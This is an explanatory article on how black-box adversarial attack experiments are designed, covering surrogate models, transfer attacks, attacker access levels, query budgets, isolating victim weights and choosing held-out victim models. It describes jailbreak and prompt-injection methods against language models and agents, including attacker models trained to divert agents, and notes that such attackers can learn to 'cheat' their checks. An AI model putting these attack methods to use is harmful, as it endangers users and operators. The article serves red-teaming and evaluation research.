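# Black-box attack experiments on sets of victim models: set-up, attacker size and the measurement of transfer

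## What does it mean to attack a model whose internals are hidden?

A black-box attack experiment tests how well an AI model resists an outsider by having an attacker, usually another program, try to make it misbehave. The attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) or to the workings of any defences around it. The method began in the 2010s with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Most current work concerns large language models, the text generators behind chatbots, and agents, which are language models that can also use tools such as a browser or an email account. Outsiders to a commercial system are in much the same position as this attacker, since they can usually only send inputs and read the outputs.

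### The four roles

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) slightly altered the pixels of a stop-sign photograph. People still saw a stop sign, but a program that classifies road signs labelled it a yield sign. An input built to cause such a mistake is usually called an adversarial example, and the program being attacked is the victim model. The attacker is the procedure that computed the new pixels. It used a surrogate, a second sign classifier that the researchers had trained themselves and could inspect freely. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded, and here it only has to compare the victim's label with the true one.

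When the victim is a chat model, language models can fill every role in the attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker model a harmful request that the victim ought to refuse. The attacker wrote a prompt meant to get the victim to comply, the victim answered, and a judge model graded the answer and sent feedback to the attacker for its next try. Each attack had up to 25 attempts. A different judge, which gave the attacker no feedback, then scored all the victim's answers, because an attacker guided by one judge may get better at satisfying that judge without getting better at eliciting harm.

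This design has no surrogate. It would have one if the researchers had developed their prompts on some other model and only then sent them to the victim. (Many papers, this one included, call the victim the "target".)

### White-box and black-box access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit queries.

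The difference matters because of gradients. A neural network is a very long formula, and anyone who holds the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel of an image would raise or lower the network's error. The simplest attack takes one step in the harmful direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ c(F, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, F the network, c a measure of the network's error, and ε the size of the step. ∇ₓ stands for the gradient, which measures how sensitive the error is to each pixel. Without the weights of F, an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly. The same holds for language-model attacks that use gradients to choose words.

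*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) treats white-box tests as the worst case, an empirical upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, and black-box tests as the realistic case. However, a black-box test can expose a weakness that a naive white-box test misses. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes defences that make a model's gradient useless to an attacker without correcting the model's underlying mistakes. Attacks that rely on that gradient fail, but adversarial examples made for a different model still fool the defended one.

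Goodfellow also rightly complains that researchers use "black box" inconsistently. Papernot and colleagues' attacker could query the victim and see the label it returned, while Demontis and colleagues' attacker could not query it at all. Many levels of knowledge fall between full and none, and these are often called grey-box. For instance, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) puts attacks in this middle group if they use the probabilities a language model assigns to its next words.

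### Querying the victim, or practising elsewhere

An attacker without gradients has two basic options. One is to query the victim and adapt to its outputs. Against an image classifier, the attacker sends many slightly different images and observes how the output changes. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the missing gradient. Otherwise, it has to search along the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks on chat models work the same way, with text prompts instead of images. OpenAI describes its internal attack model, GPT-Red, as sending a prompt, observing how a GPT model responds, and iterating.

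Querying a model helps an attacker only if the answers contain something to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small attacker model by rewarding it for each success against GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial OpenAI model. Every attempt failed, so every reward was zero and the attacker learned nothing. Queries also cost money, and a stream of suspicious ones can expose the attacker.

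The other option is a transfer attack. The attacker develops the attack on a surrogate, with as much access and as many tries as it likes, and then sends the finished attack to the victim. Goodfellow distinguishes two ways to get a surrogate. Attackers who train one on their own data depend partly on luck, since nothing guarantees that the two models will make the same mistakes. Attackers who can query the victim may instead train the surrogate to copy its answers, and can improve their odds by putting in more work. Attackers of language models may not need to train a surrogate at all. NIST points out that many capable models are free to download, and that attacks that work on them sometimes also work on closed commercial models.

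*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a transferred attacker outperformed one trained directly against the victim. The researchers trained one attacker against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed content filter, and another against the downloadable Qwen2.5-32B. They then tested both on GLM, allowing 128 attempts per harmful request. The attacker trained on GLM succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and the one trained on Qwen on 92.5%. The researchers suspect that the weaker Qwen model gave its attacker more early successes to learn from, which Yin's attacker lacked. The difference is small and comes from a single pair of models, so it shows only that training directly against the victim is not always better.

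### Where the idea of transfer came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report that adversarial examples carry over between networks. They had white-box access to the networks they attacked. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign l to x + r. The search worked on every network they studied. In one example, a network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though they were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

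To test whether this was an accident of training in one network, the researchers split a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained networks on each half. They altered digits until one network got all of them wrong, then showed the same digits to a network trained on the other half. The second network got 5.9% wrong, a small increase from 2.1% for unaltered digits. Many more mistakes carried over when the researchers enlarged the alterations by a little over half. The second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

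Szegedy and colleagues presented this as a puzzle about how networks learn. Papernot and colleagues turned it into a practical attack on a system they could not open. Their victim was a digit classifier run by MetaMind, a company that trained models for customers automatically and returned one label per image. The attack combined both strategies:

1. The researchers collected a few starting images. In one version they drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad.
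2. They asked the victim to label the images and trained a surrogate on the answers.
3. They made new images by shifting the old ones in the directions to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, had the victim label those as well, and retrained the surrogate. Six rounds of doubling turned the 100 drawings into 6,400 images.
4. They computed adversarial examples on the surrogate, using the gradient formula above, and sent them to the victim.

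MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of these examples, and 84.24% when the starting images came from the standard digit collection instead of the trackpad. The surrogate built from hand-drawn digits classified only 67.00% of ordinary digits correctly, but the attack only required its boundaries between digits to be in roughly the same places as the victim's. Similar attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google reached 96.19% and 88.94%, using much simpler statistical models as surrogates. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), examined transfer between different kinds of model more broadly.

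The researchers called the MetaMind test "properly-blinded" because they had no way to look inside the network. They had uploaded its training data themselves, though, so only the model was hidden from them. They used the trackpad digits to check whether this mattered, and the attack still worked, with a modest loss of success. High success on the surrogate did not guarantee similar success on the victim, however. In their road-sign experiment, more than 98% of the altered images fooled the surrogates, but only 64% to 69% fooled the victim at the same strength of alteration.

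### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most work on attacking language models deals with two kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user, working through the chat window or the API, and the harm lies in what the model produces.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads while working for an honest user, such as a web page, a code repository or the output of a tool. The text diverts the agent from the user's task to one the attacker chose, such as leaking private data. The attack works because trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, to separate it from the case where users themselves try to override the instructions of the company that built the application.

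Whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a jailbreak is a matter of degree, and judges disagree about it. For injections, Yin and colleagues could use a yes-or-no test of whether the agent carried out the planted task. Their attacker could query the victim and learn the result, whereas a real attacker who plants text on a web page may never see how a stranger's agent reacts to it. Their setting fits an adversary who opens an account with the same service and practises there first.

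### Why the experiment is a simulation

In many of these studies, the researchers have the victim's weights on their own computer. Of the 600-odd attacker-victim pairs that Panfilov and colleagues tested, more than 150 had closed commercial models as victims, and the rest had models that anyone can download. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) states that it ran four open models locally but did not give the attacker the models' gradients, their internals or the raw scores behind their output. The attacking program received only text, as if the victim were on a company's servers.

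One reason to work this way is that commercial services charge for queries and may object to the research. Limbach and colleagues first meant to attack OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary tests, even though they had a research access grant for this kind of work. For similar reasons, they then decided not to attack Anthropic's models. Papernot and colleagues had already done much of their tuning on a locally trained stand-in, to send fewer queries to MetaMind's service. A downloaded model also doesn't change over time, so another team can repeat the experiment.

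A drawback of running the victim locally is that the researcher has to keep the attacker ignorant of its internals, as the company did with MetaMind. Only careful design stops information about the victim from shaping the attack. A model downloaded on its own also lacks the filters that a company may place around it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) attacked seven models through text alone and describes this as the realistic scenario for deployed systems. That seems right about the attacker's access, but less clearly right about the defenses the attacker would face. Some teams do attack the commercial service itself, as in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which reached its three victims through a hosted interface and saw only the text they returned.

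### Why one victim is not enough

A successful attack on one model may exploit a quirk of that model, such as a gap in its safety training that competitors' models don't share. The ranking of attacks can also depend on the victim, so testing on one model may not show which attack is stronger on others. Limbach and colleagues compared two established jailbreak methods, allowing each 512 answers per harmful request. Best-of-N, which keeps sampling variations of a request, succeeded on 73% of requests against Llama 3 8B and 50% against Qwen2.5 7B. PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt after each answer, succeeded on 33% against Llama and 83% against Qwen.

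Researchers therefore use a set of victims and try to vary its members. *AMT-X* (2026) used six models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral so that the results would not reflect just one company's approach to safety training.

Testing an attacker on further victims also helps to show what it has learned. By first training against easier models, Yin and colleagues eventually produced an attacker that beat GPT-5.6-Terra, which is harder to attack than the related GPT-6-Luna, in 45.0% of test cases within ten tries. With no further training, the same attacker succeeded in 47.3% of cases against Luna and 35.5% against Muse-Spark-1.2. The Muse-Spark result makes it much less likely that the attacker had merely found a flaw specific to Terra, because Muse-Spark comes from a different developer. The Luna result is weaker evidence, since one company made both GPT models and may have trained them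 alike.

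## What may the attacker see, and what leaks in unnoticed?

A black-box attacker may see anything from a single word of output to a log of everything an agent did. Researchers can also help the attacker unintentionally through the data, surrogates and settings they use to build the attack.

### Grades of access

The most restricted attacker cannot query the victim at all. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, called this attacker "blind" and kept "black-box" for one that can send inputs and read the labels. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gave the example of a malware writer who may need to get past a company's detection program without ever being able to test the malware against it. Blind attacks can still succeed. Hosseini and colleagues trained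 a surrogate on 100 labelled digits and used it to alter other digits. A network they had never queried gave 66% of the altered digits the wrong label they had chosen.

At the next grade, the attacker can query the victim but gets only its final answer, which is a label from a classifier or text from a language model. Above that, the victim also returns scores. A classifier may give its confidence in the top few labels or in all of them, and a language model may give the probability of each possible next word. Scores can show the attacker that a change to the input brought the model closer to a mistake even when the answer stayed the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two black-box settings for language models, "generation only" and "with logits" (logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities).

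More access doesn't automatically produce a stronger attack. Many commercial services return the top few scores, but Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for that setting. They built a better one, and it still did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so having them shouldn't hurt. The label-only attack probably did better because researchers have put much more work into attacks of that kind.

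With language models that reason before answering, the attacker's access also depends on whether the company shows the user all of the reasoning, a summary or nothing. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) gives some idea of how much seeing the full reasoning helps attacks that try to work out whether a text was in the victim's training data. With the reasoning visible, these attacks were around 23.8% better in balanced accuracy than earlier methods that had to query the model repeatedly without it.

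An attacker may be able to recover some of a model's reasoning even when it is hidden. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), the attacker sees only answers and summaries, but uses a weaker model whose reasoning is public to train a second model that expands summaries into full reasoning. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) examines whether a user can extract the reasoning through prompts alone. A model might make up plausible reasoning when asked, so the researchers compare the extracted text with the hidden original.

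The highest grade of access short of white-box is the full record of an agent's actions, often called its trajectory. It includes the tools the agent called, what they returned, and what the agent did next. OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red sometimes gets this record. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the model often also gets the victim's token likelihoods, the probabilities the victim assigned to each piece of text. The paper still describes this as black-box access because GPT-Red has no access to weights or gradients.

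### The same word for different experiments

Experiments differ in what the model returns to the attacker and in which part of the input the attacker may change. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which tests models that choose from a list of options, separates four input channels. The attacker may write part of the text the model reads, add words to an option's description, add a new option, or change how the text is encoded without changing what a reader sees. An adaptive attacker in that study also gets the model's output probabilities, which still counts as "black-box".

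| Study | What comes back from a query | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, "blind" | No queries allowed | The image, within a limit |
| Hosseini and colleagues, "black-box" | The label | The image, within a limit |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* | Text | The whole prompt |
| Yin and colleagues | Whether the injection worked; no logits | Text added to material the agent reads |
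| *Antares-Smaug*, adaptive | Output probabilities | One of four channels |
| Wallace and colleagues | Sometimes the full trajectory, often token likelihoods | One tool response, or some unprivileged files |

The success signal in Yin and colleagues' experiment carries at most one bit per query, but even an outsider who can read the victim's answers may lack it. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary answer doesn't reveal whether an injection worked, so the outsider would have to build something to interpret it. The defence tested in that study held in 87% of cases against an attacker who saw only outputs, and in 87% against one with white-box access. But with 30 scenarios per attacker, the 95% interval for each rate runs from 70% to 95%, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable advantage for the white-box attacker.

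Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. Yin and colleagues give theirs the user's request and the material the agent will read. Wallace and colleagues typically show GPT-Red the latest user message and the original version of the tool response or file it will alter. Someone planting text on a public web page would usually have to guess the user's request. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, instead denies its black-box attacker some access that paying customers sometimes have: the attacker may not fine-tune the victim or write the opening words of its reply.

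None of these choices is wrong in itself. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its own models and remove them through training, and a well-informed attacker helps with that. But the same results would be a poor estimate of what an outsider could do with only chat access.

### Hiding the victim in code

Researchers who run the victim on their own computers can keep its weights from the attacker with a wrapper, a small program that stands between the two and handles every query:

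1. It accepts only the part of the input that the attacker may control, and inserts this in the permitted place.
2. It rejects anything that breaks the rules, such as text that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. It counts the query and stops answering once the attacker has used up its budget.
4. It runs the victim and passes back the permitted fields, for example the final text, and nothing else.

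GPT-Red queries its victim through a tool. It writes its attack into a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the attack at a spot chosen in advance, such as one particular search result, then runs the victim and returns the results. Wallace and colleagues check attacks with a mix of ordinary code and language models, and an invalid attack earns no reward in training. Otherwise, they explain, an attacker could learn to "cheat" by editing things no realistic adversary could reach. For instance, an attacker who controls a web page doesn't control the victim's search tool.

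The wrapper's designer has to decide whether a rejected attack uses up a query and what error messages may reveal about the defence, and both decisions are easy to overlook. GPT-Red has a terminal in which it can run code. An attacker like this might find a way around the wrapper if it shared a machine with the victim's weights, so the attacker and the weights need to be properly isolated from each other.

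### Knowledge from before the first query

No wrapper can catch information that shaped the attack before it started. Hosseini and colleagues' "blind" attacker, for example, never queried the victim, but its 100 digits came from the same standard collection as the victim's training data. The attacker therefore knew what the victim's inputs looked like and which ten labels the victim could give.

Overlap with the victim's training data is harder to spot when the attacker downloads a surrogate. An attacker who has no images still benefits from such overlap if the downloaded classifier was trained on nearly the same images as the victim. Suya and colleagues therefore sort these attacks by the data used to train the surrogate, not by the data the attacker holds. They found that most research on attacks without queries assumed complete overlap with the victim's data. They found no attacks of this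 kind in which the attacker had plenty of data that overlapped only partly or not at all, although they think this situation is common in practice. An attacker can collect any number of images from the internet, but probably can't reproduce a company's private training set.

### A "pure" black-box test

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, set out to measure how much this kind of knowledge helps. They listed 18 earlier attacks and found that in most, the surrogate and the victim shared both training data and class labels. They classed even the attack by Papernot and colleagues on hidden classifiers as sharing labels, though not training data.

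Their own experiment withheld two kinds of advance knowledge, which they call priors, from the attacker: the victim's training data and its number of classes. The victims were three widely used classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2) trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To avoid using ImageNet's images, the researchers downloaded about 2 million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google. They picked 25 classes, removed mislabelled pictures by hand, and trained surrogates that could tell apart only 2, 14 or 25 classes. They then trained another network to generate "universal" perturbations, patterns of pixel changes that each work on many images. They added these patterns to ImageNet photographs and measured how far the victims' accuracy fell.

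For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates that shared the victims' training data and 1,000 classes. The table gives the average fall in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Surrogates used together | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | Victim's data and 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not reported | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
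| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not reported | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Without the priors, the 25-class surrogates did about 4 to 14 points worse. The table supports Jalwana and colleagues' conclusion that earlier work overestimated transfer. But the attack kept at least four-fifths of its effect in every row, so most of the transfer they measured did not depend on these priors.

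The comparison doesn't completely isolate the priors. The ImageNet surrogates were also trained on a far larger dataset, so some of their advantage may come from being better classifiers. The number of classes is also hard to separate from the amount of data. Going from 2 to 25 classes added 20 points in the first row, but each class had roughly 1,000 training images, so surrogates with more classes were probably trained on more images.

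The researchers also reversed the roles, attacking their own small classifiers with ImageNet surrogates. With three surrogates, accuracy fell by 33.79 points for two-class victims, 43.87 for 14-class victims and 27.31 for 25-class victims. These results only partly fit the researchers' interpretation that attacks transfer better when surrogate and victim have similar numbers of classes.

The setting wasn't entirely black-box either. The surrogates included a MobileNet, VGGs and ResNets, the same three design families as the victims. The researchers also used ImageNet's class names to decide which pictures to download, and an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's classes wouldn't have known what to search for.

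It's debatable whether an experiment should remove all of the attacker's prior knowledge. Nasr and colleagues follow a long tradition in computer security and assume that the attacker knows how the system is designed, so that a defence gets no credit for secrecy. Real attackers may well know that a victim was trained on a public dataset. Removing all prior knowledge gives a better estimate of what an ignorant outsider can do, while assuming knowledge of the design is better for deciding whether to rely on a defence. The problem arises when a paper describes the attacker as ignorant despite granting it such knowledge.

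### What queries to the victim add

Measuring the value of queries requires running nearly the same attack with and without them. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) does this with VISTA, an attack on models that read both images and text. VISTA slightly alters a photograph so that the victim describes a different picture that the attacker chose. In one example, three commercial models described a panda as a dog.

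VISTA calculates the pixel changes on eight open image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into numbers. To decide where to put the changes, it covers parts of the photograph and asks a "probing" model about what remains. Parts that strongly affect the answers are altered more. VISTA asks three questions about each of 40 covered versions and one about the original, for a total of 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries per image. In the query-free variant, the probing model is Qwen3-VL, an open model running on the researchers' own hardware. The other variant sends the 121 queries to the victim.

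| Victim | No victim queries | 61 victim queries | 121 victim queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 59% | 70% |

Querying the victim 121 times raised success by 4 to 6 points, a small gain that is uncertain with 100 image pairs per victim. On Claude, for example, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 54.2% to 72.7% without queries and from 60.4% to 78.1% with them. The gain appears on all three victims, however, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Comparing the two variants only on the image pairs where their results differed would have been a more sensitive test.

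With only 61 queries, the attack did slightly worse than the version that never contacted the victim. Apparently, studying a different model thoroughly was at least as useful as querying the victim briefly. More than 121 queries added at most 2 points. Jalwana and colleagues report a gain of similar size for image classifiers. They had the victim label 10,000 generated images per class and retrained their surrogates on those labels, which improved the attack by 5.1%.

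Both comparisons start from a transfer attack that already works, so they don't show that queries generally add about five points. The gain depends heavily on how the attacker uses the queries. AttackVLM, an older method that estimates gradients from the victim's answers, used about 800 queries per image and succeeded at most 3% of the time on these three victims.

### Shared families and settings tuned on the test victims

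Two other kinds of leak may have contributed to VISTA's query-free results. The first is a family connection between surrogate and victim. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also attacked five open models, including two from the Qwen family, like the probing model, and one from the InternVL family, which supplied one of the encoders. The second is a shared component. Success was highest, at 81%, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which belongs to neither family but processes images with a version of the CLIP encoder that is also one of VISTA's eight surrogates. The attacker therefore effectively had white-box access to one component of that victim.

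Nobody outside the companies can check whether the commercial victims share parts with the surrogates. A surrogate may also have learned from a victim's outputs (distillation) without the attacker knowing.

The other leak comes from choosing an attack's settings by how well they work on the test victims. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the same settings for every victim, which rules out tuning the attack to each victim separately. But they compared alternative settings on the same three commercial models they used for their main results. The comparison below shows the query-free variant with different weights on the signals that determine where it alters the image.

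| Weights | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93% | 81% | 64% | 79.3% |
| All equal | 86% | 77% | 68% | 77.0% |
| More weight on changes in the description | 95% | 75% | 53% | 74.3% |
| More weight on shifts towards the attacker's picture | 85% | 73% | 68% | 75.3% |

The default weights have the highest average. If the researchers chose them after seeing these numbers, the "query-free" attack drew on many answers from its victims, even though no single image did. The effect of the weights isn't trivial compared with that of querying the victim. On GPT-5, switching from equal to default weights gained 7 points, while querying gained 4. On Claude, equal weights without queries came within 2 points of the querying variant. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing all settings on other models and using the test victims only once, at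 the end.

### What a threat model should state

A threat model is a paper's description of what its attacker knows, can do and wants. For a black-box experiment, it should state:

- **The goal**, including whether any mistake by the victim counts or only one the attacker chose.
- **The channel**: which part of the input the attacker may change, and by how much.
- **What each query returns**, field by field: label or text, scores, reasoning, trajectory. Any success signal or feedback from a judge belongs here too.
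- **The query budget** for each test case, and whether rejected inputs and the final scored attempt count towards it.
- **Advance knowledge** of the user's task, the system prompt, the defence, and the victim's training data and classes.
- **The surrogates and probing models**, with their training data as far as anyone knows it, and any family, component or distillation link to a victim.
- **Which models the researchers used to choose the attack's settings.** Queries made during development count as access, even if the finished attack makes none.
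- **How the code enforces all this**, particularly when the victim's weights are on the same machine as the attacker.

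## How is a set of victim models chosen and divided?

Researchers usually want a success rate measured on a few models to hold for others they didn't test. Whether it holds depends on which victims they chose and how many of those victims they had already used to develop the attack.

### How victims should differ

The most obvious difference between victim models is the developer. Developers usually release models in families, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, whose members tend to share training data and methods. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models had very similar weaknesses, with correlations of around 0.9. But a family can change between generations, and newer models are sometimes easier to attack. In the same study, Llama 3 8B was easier to attack than either of two Llama 2 models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*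 found a similar result for the two kinds of attack tried on all three of its models. Attacks succeeded most often against the newest, Fable 5.1, at 8.19% of attempts, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5.

Attacks tend to transfer more easily from large models to small ones than the other way round, so a set of small victims can make an attack look more general than it is. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter one in 92.0% of cases within four tries.

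Victims also differ in how they were trained to resist attacks. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), jailbreaks spread over several messages could recover from an early refusal by Qwen2.5-7B, but rarely from one by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that forced a chosen wrong label on 93.6% of the images shown to one ordinary classifier, but on only 0.2% for a classifier whose training had included attacked images.

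Some victims have filters that inspect the prompt or the answer. Attacks that *JailBound* (2026) developed on a Qwen model succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 20.8% of the time on average, much less often than against several open models. The paper suggests filters, scale and safety training as possible reasons, but its results can't separate them because the commercial victim differs from the open ones in all three respects. A team can isolate the effect of a filter by testing one open model with and without it.

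### Why ten siblings count for less than ten unrelated models

If ten victims always behave alike, testing all ten gives no more information than testing one. Statisticians express this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of victims and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Ten victims count as ten when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, provide numbers for the formula. They used small language models pretrained on 25 different collections of data, with three runs per collection that differed only in random seed. They put each model through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts.

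Some models broke more often than others. The training data accounted for 49% of that variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the later examples for 19%. Two models with the same data thus have 49% of the variance in common, and two copies of the same pretrained model have 81%. Using these shares as ρ gives:

| Ten victims | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one pretrained model | 0.81 | 1.2 |
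| Separate pretraining runs on the same data | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Models trained on different data | 0 | 10 |

The middle row is a rough estimate because the 95% interval for the 49% share runs from 12% to 70%, which puts the effective number between 1.4 and 4.8. The last row is generous, since all 150 models had the same architecture and the same safety training data.

Which prompts break a model, however, depended more on whether models shared a pretrained model than on whether they shared training data. Copies of one pretrained model correlated at 0.984, separate runs on the same data at 0.811, and models trained on different data at 0.779. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in 67% of pairs that shared a pretrained model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. A victim set with three fine-tuned versions of one base model therefore contains close to one victim. Models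 from the same family that the developer pretrained separately, such as different sizes, add more, at least for finding out which attacks work.

Evidence on whether family labels predict shared failures is mixed. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, gave ordinary questions about pictures to 17 models from eight families. Accuracy on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, and the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent ones. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear family effect after adjusting for capability, and neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). None of these three papers studied attacks. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studied attackers who tamper with training data, found a Mistral and a Qwen model more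 alike than two generations of Llama. The family name is probably best treated as a proxy for facts that are harder to look up, such as a common base model or training on another model's outputs.

### Building, tuning and testing

A careful study splits its victims into building, tuning and held-out groups. The researchers develop the attack against the building victims, which include any surrogates and any models whose answers train the attacker. They use the tuning victims to choose between versions and settings of the attack, and they don't use the held-out victims until the attack is final.

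Choosing settings on the test victims would leak information about them into the attack, the risk already seen with VISTA. The same leak occurs if the researchers see a poor result, adjust the attack and test again on the same held-out victims, because they have then used those victims for tuning.

Published studies don't always keep the groups apart. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (2024) reported results on nine image classifiers, two of which the researchers had used as stand-in victims while building the attack. The paper discloses this, so readers can exclude those two, but an average over all nine mixes models used to build the attack with new ones.

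Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, more strictly separated the models used to develop the attack from those used to test it. They generated jailbreak prompts with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and kept the prompts that worked on most of these models. They then tested the prompts on up to 13 other models, including newer and larger versions, reasoning models, specialised models and families absent from the first four. On ten of these, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool.

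### Holding out a model or a whole family

Holding out one model from a family the attacker has practised on tests whether an attack still works on a different size or version. It is usually harder for an attack to work when the whole family is held out, because the attacker has then never practised on any of that developer's models.

*Not All Turns Matter* trained an attacker against Qwen2.5-7B, where it succeeded on 87.84% of test requests. Its success rate fell to 64.15% on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, 45.28% on Llama 3.1 8B and 43.19% on gpt-oss-20b. A study that held out only the 72B model would have overestimated the attacker's success on other model families by about 20 points. The comparison is imprecise because the paper used different judges for tests within and across families. The attacker was also a Qwen model, which may have helped it against other Qwen models.

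Attack success doesn't always drop much on victims that weren't used in training. *MJ* (2026) trained attackers against Llama 3.1 8B alone, and these attackers did almost as well on other victims. Researchers therefore have to measure the drop for each attack and can't assume a standard one.

### Why the requests need dividing too

An attacker may learn how to phrase one particular request without learning anything it can use on others, and testing it on new victims with the same requests wouldn't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues used the same 200 requests to select their prompts and to test them. That suits their purpose of building a reusable set of test prompts, but the 81.8% doesn't show how well the method would work on new requests. *Not All Turns Matter* trained on 520 requests from one public collection and tested on three others.

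Separate collections can still overlap, and the victim may have seen the test material. Chang and colleagues found benchmark prompts in their models' safety training data and removed the prompts that shared long runs of words with that data. A word-matching filter misses paraphrases, so it's safer to divide requests by topic than at random.

### What to fix and write down

A name such as "GPT-5.4" or "ResNet-50" is an incomplete description of a victim, because the model can change while its name stays the same. Wang and colleagues point out that a popular software library updated its ResNet models with stronger training, which made them more robust. Commercial models can change without the user doing anything, so a record needs the exact model identifier, the service that supplied the model and the dates of the test.

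*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this information for its victims, all of which accept images. The researchers ran seven on their own machines and reached the rest through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Some of the victims reached through OpenRouter had public weights, such as a Llama model, so "open" in a results table doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers ran the model themselves. They warn against treating a result from one version or endpoint as a measurement of others in the family.

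The settings matter as well:

- **The system prompt**, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, and the template that formats the conversation. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in set-up, including the template, can greatly change attack success.
- **Sampling settings**, which control how random the answers are and how long they may be. Chang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 (a fairly high degree of randomness) and a limit of 512 tokens.
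- **Reasoning effort**, or how much a model thinks before answering. More effort gave Nie and colleagues' victims no reliable protection, and sometimes strengthened the attack.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers who test their attack on defences they set up themselves may unintentionally set up weak ones. In 2017 Google Brain organised a competition for NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in which independent teams supplied the attacks and the victims. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

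The competition had three tracks. Entrants could submit a program that altered images to cause any wrong label, a program that altered them to cause one particular wrong label, or a classifier built to resist both. The organisers ran every attack on a set of images and then ran every defence on the altered images. The final round had 91 attacks of the first kind, 65 of the second and 107 defences.

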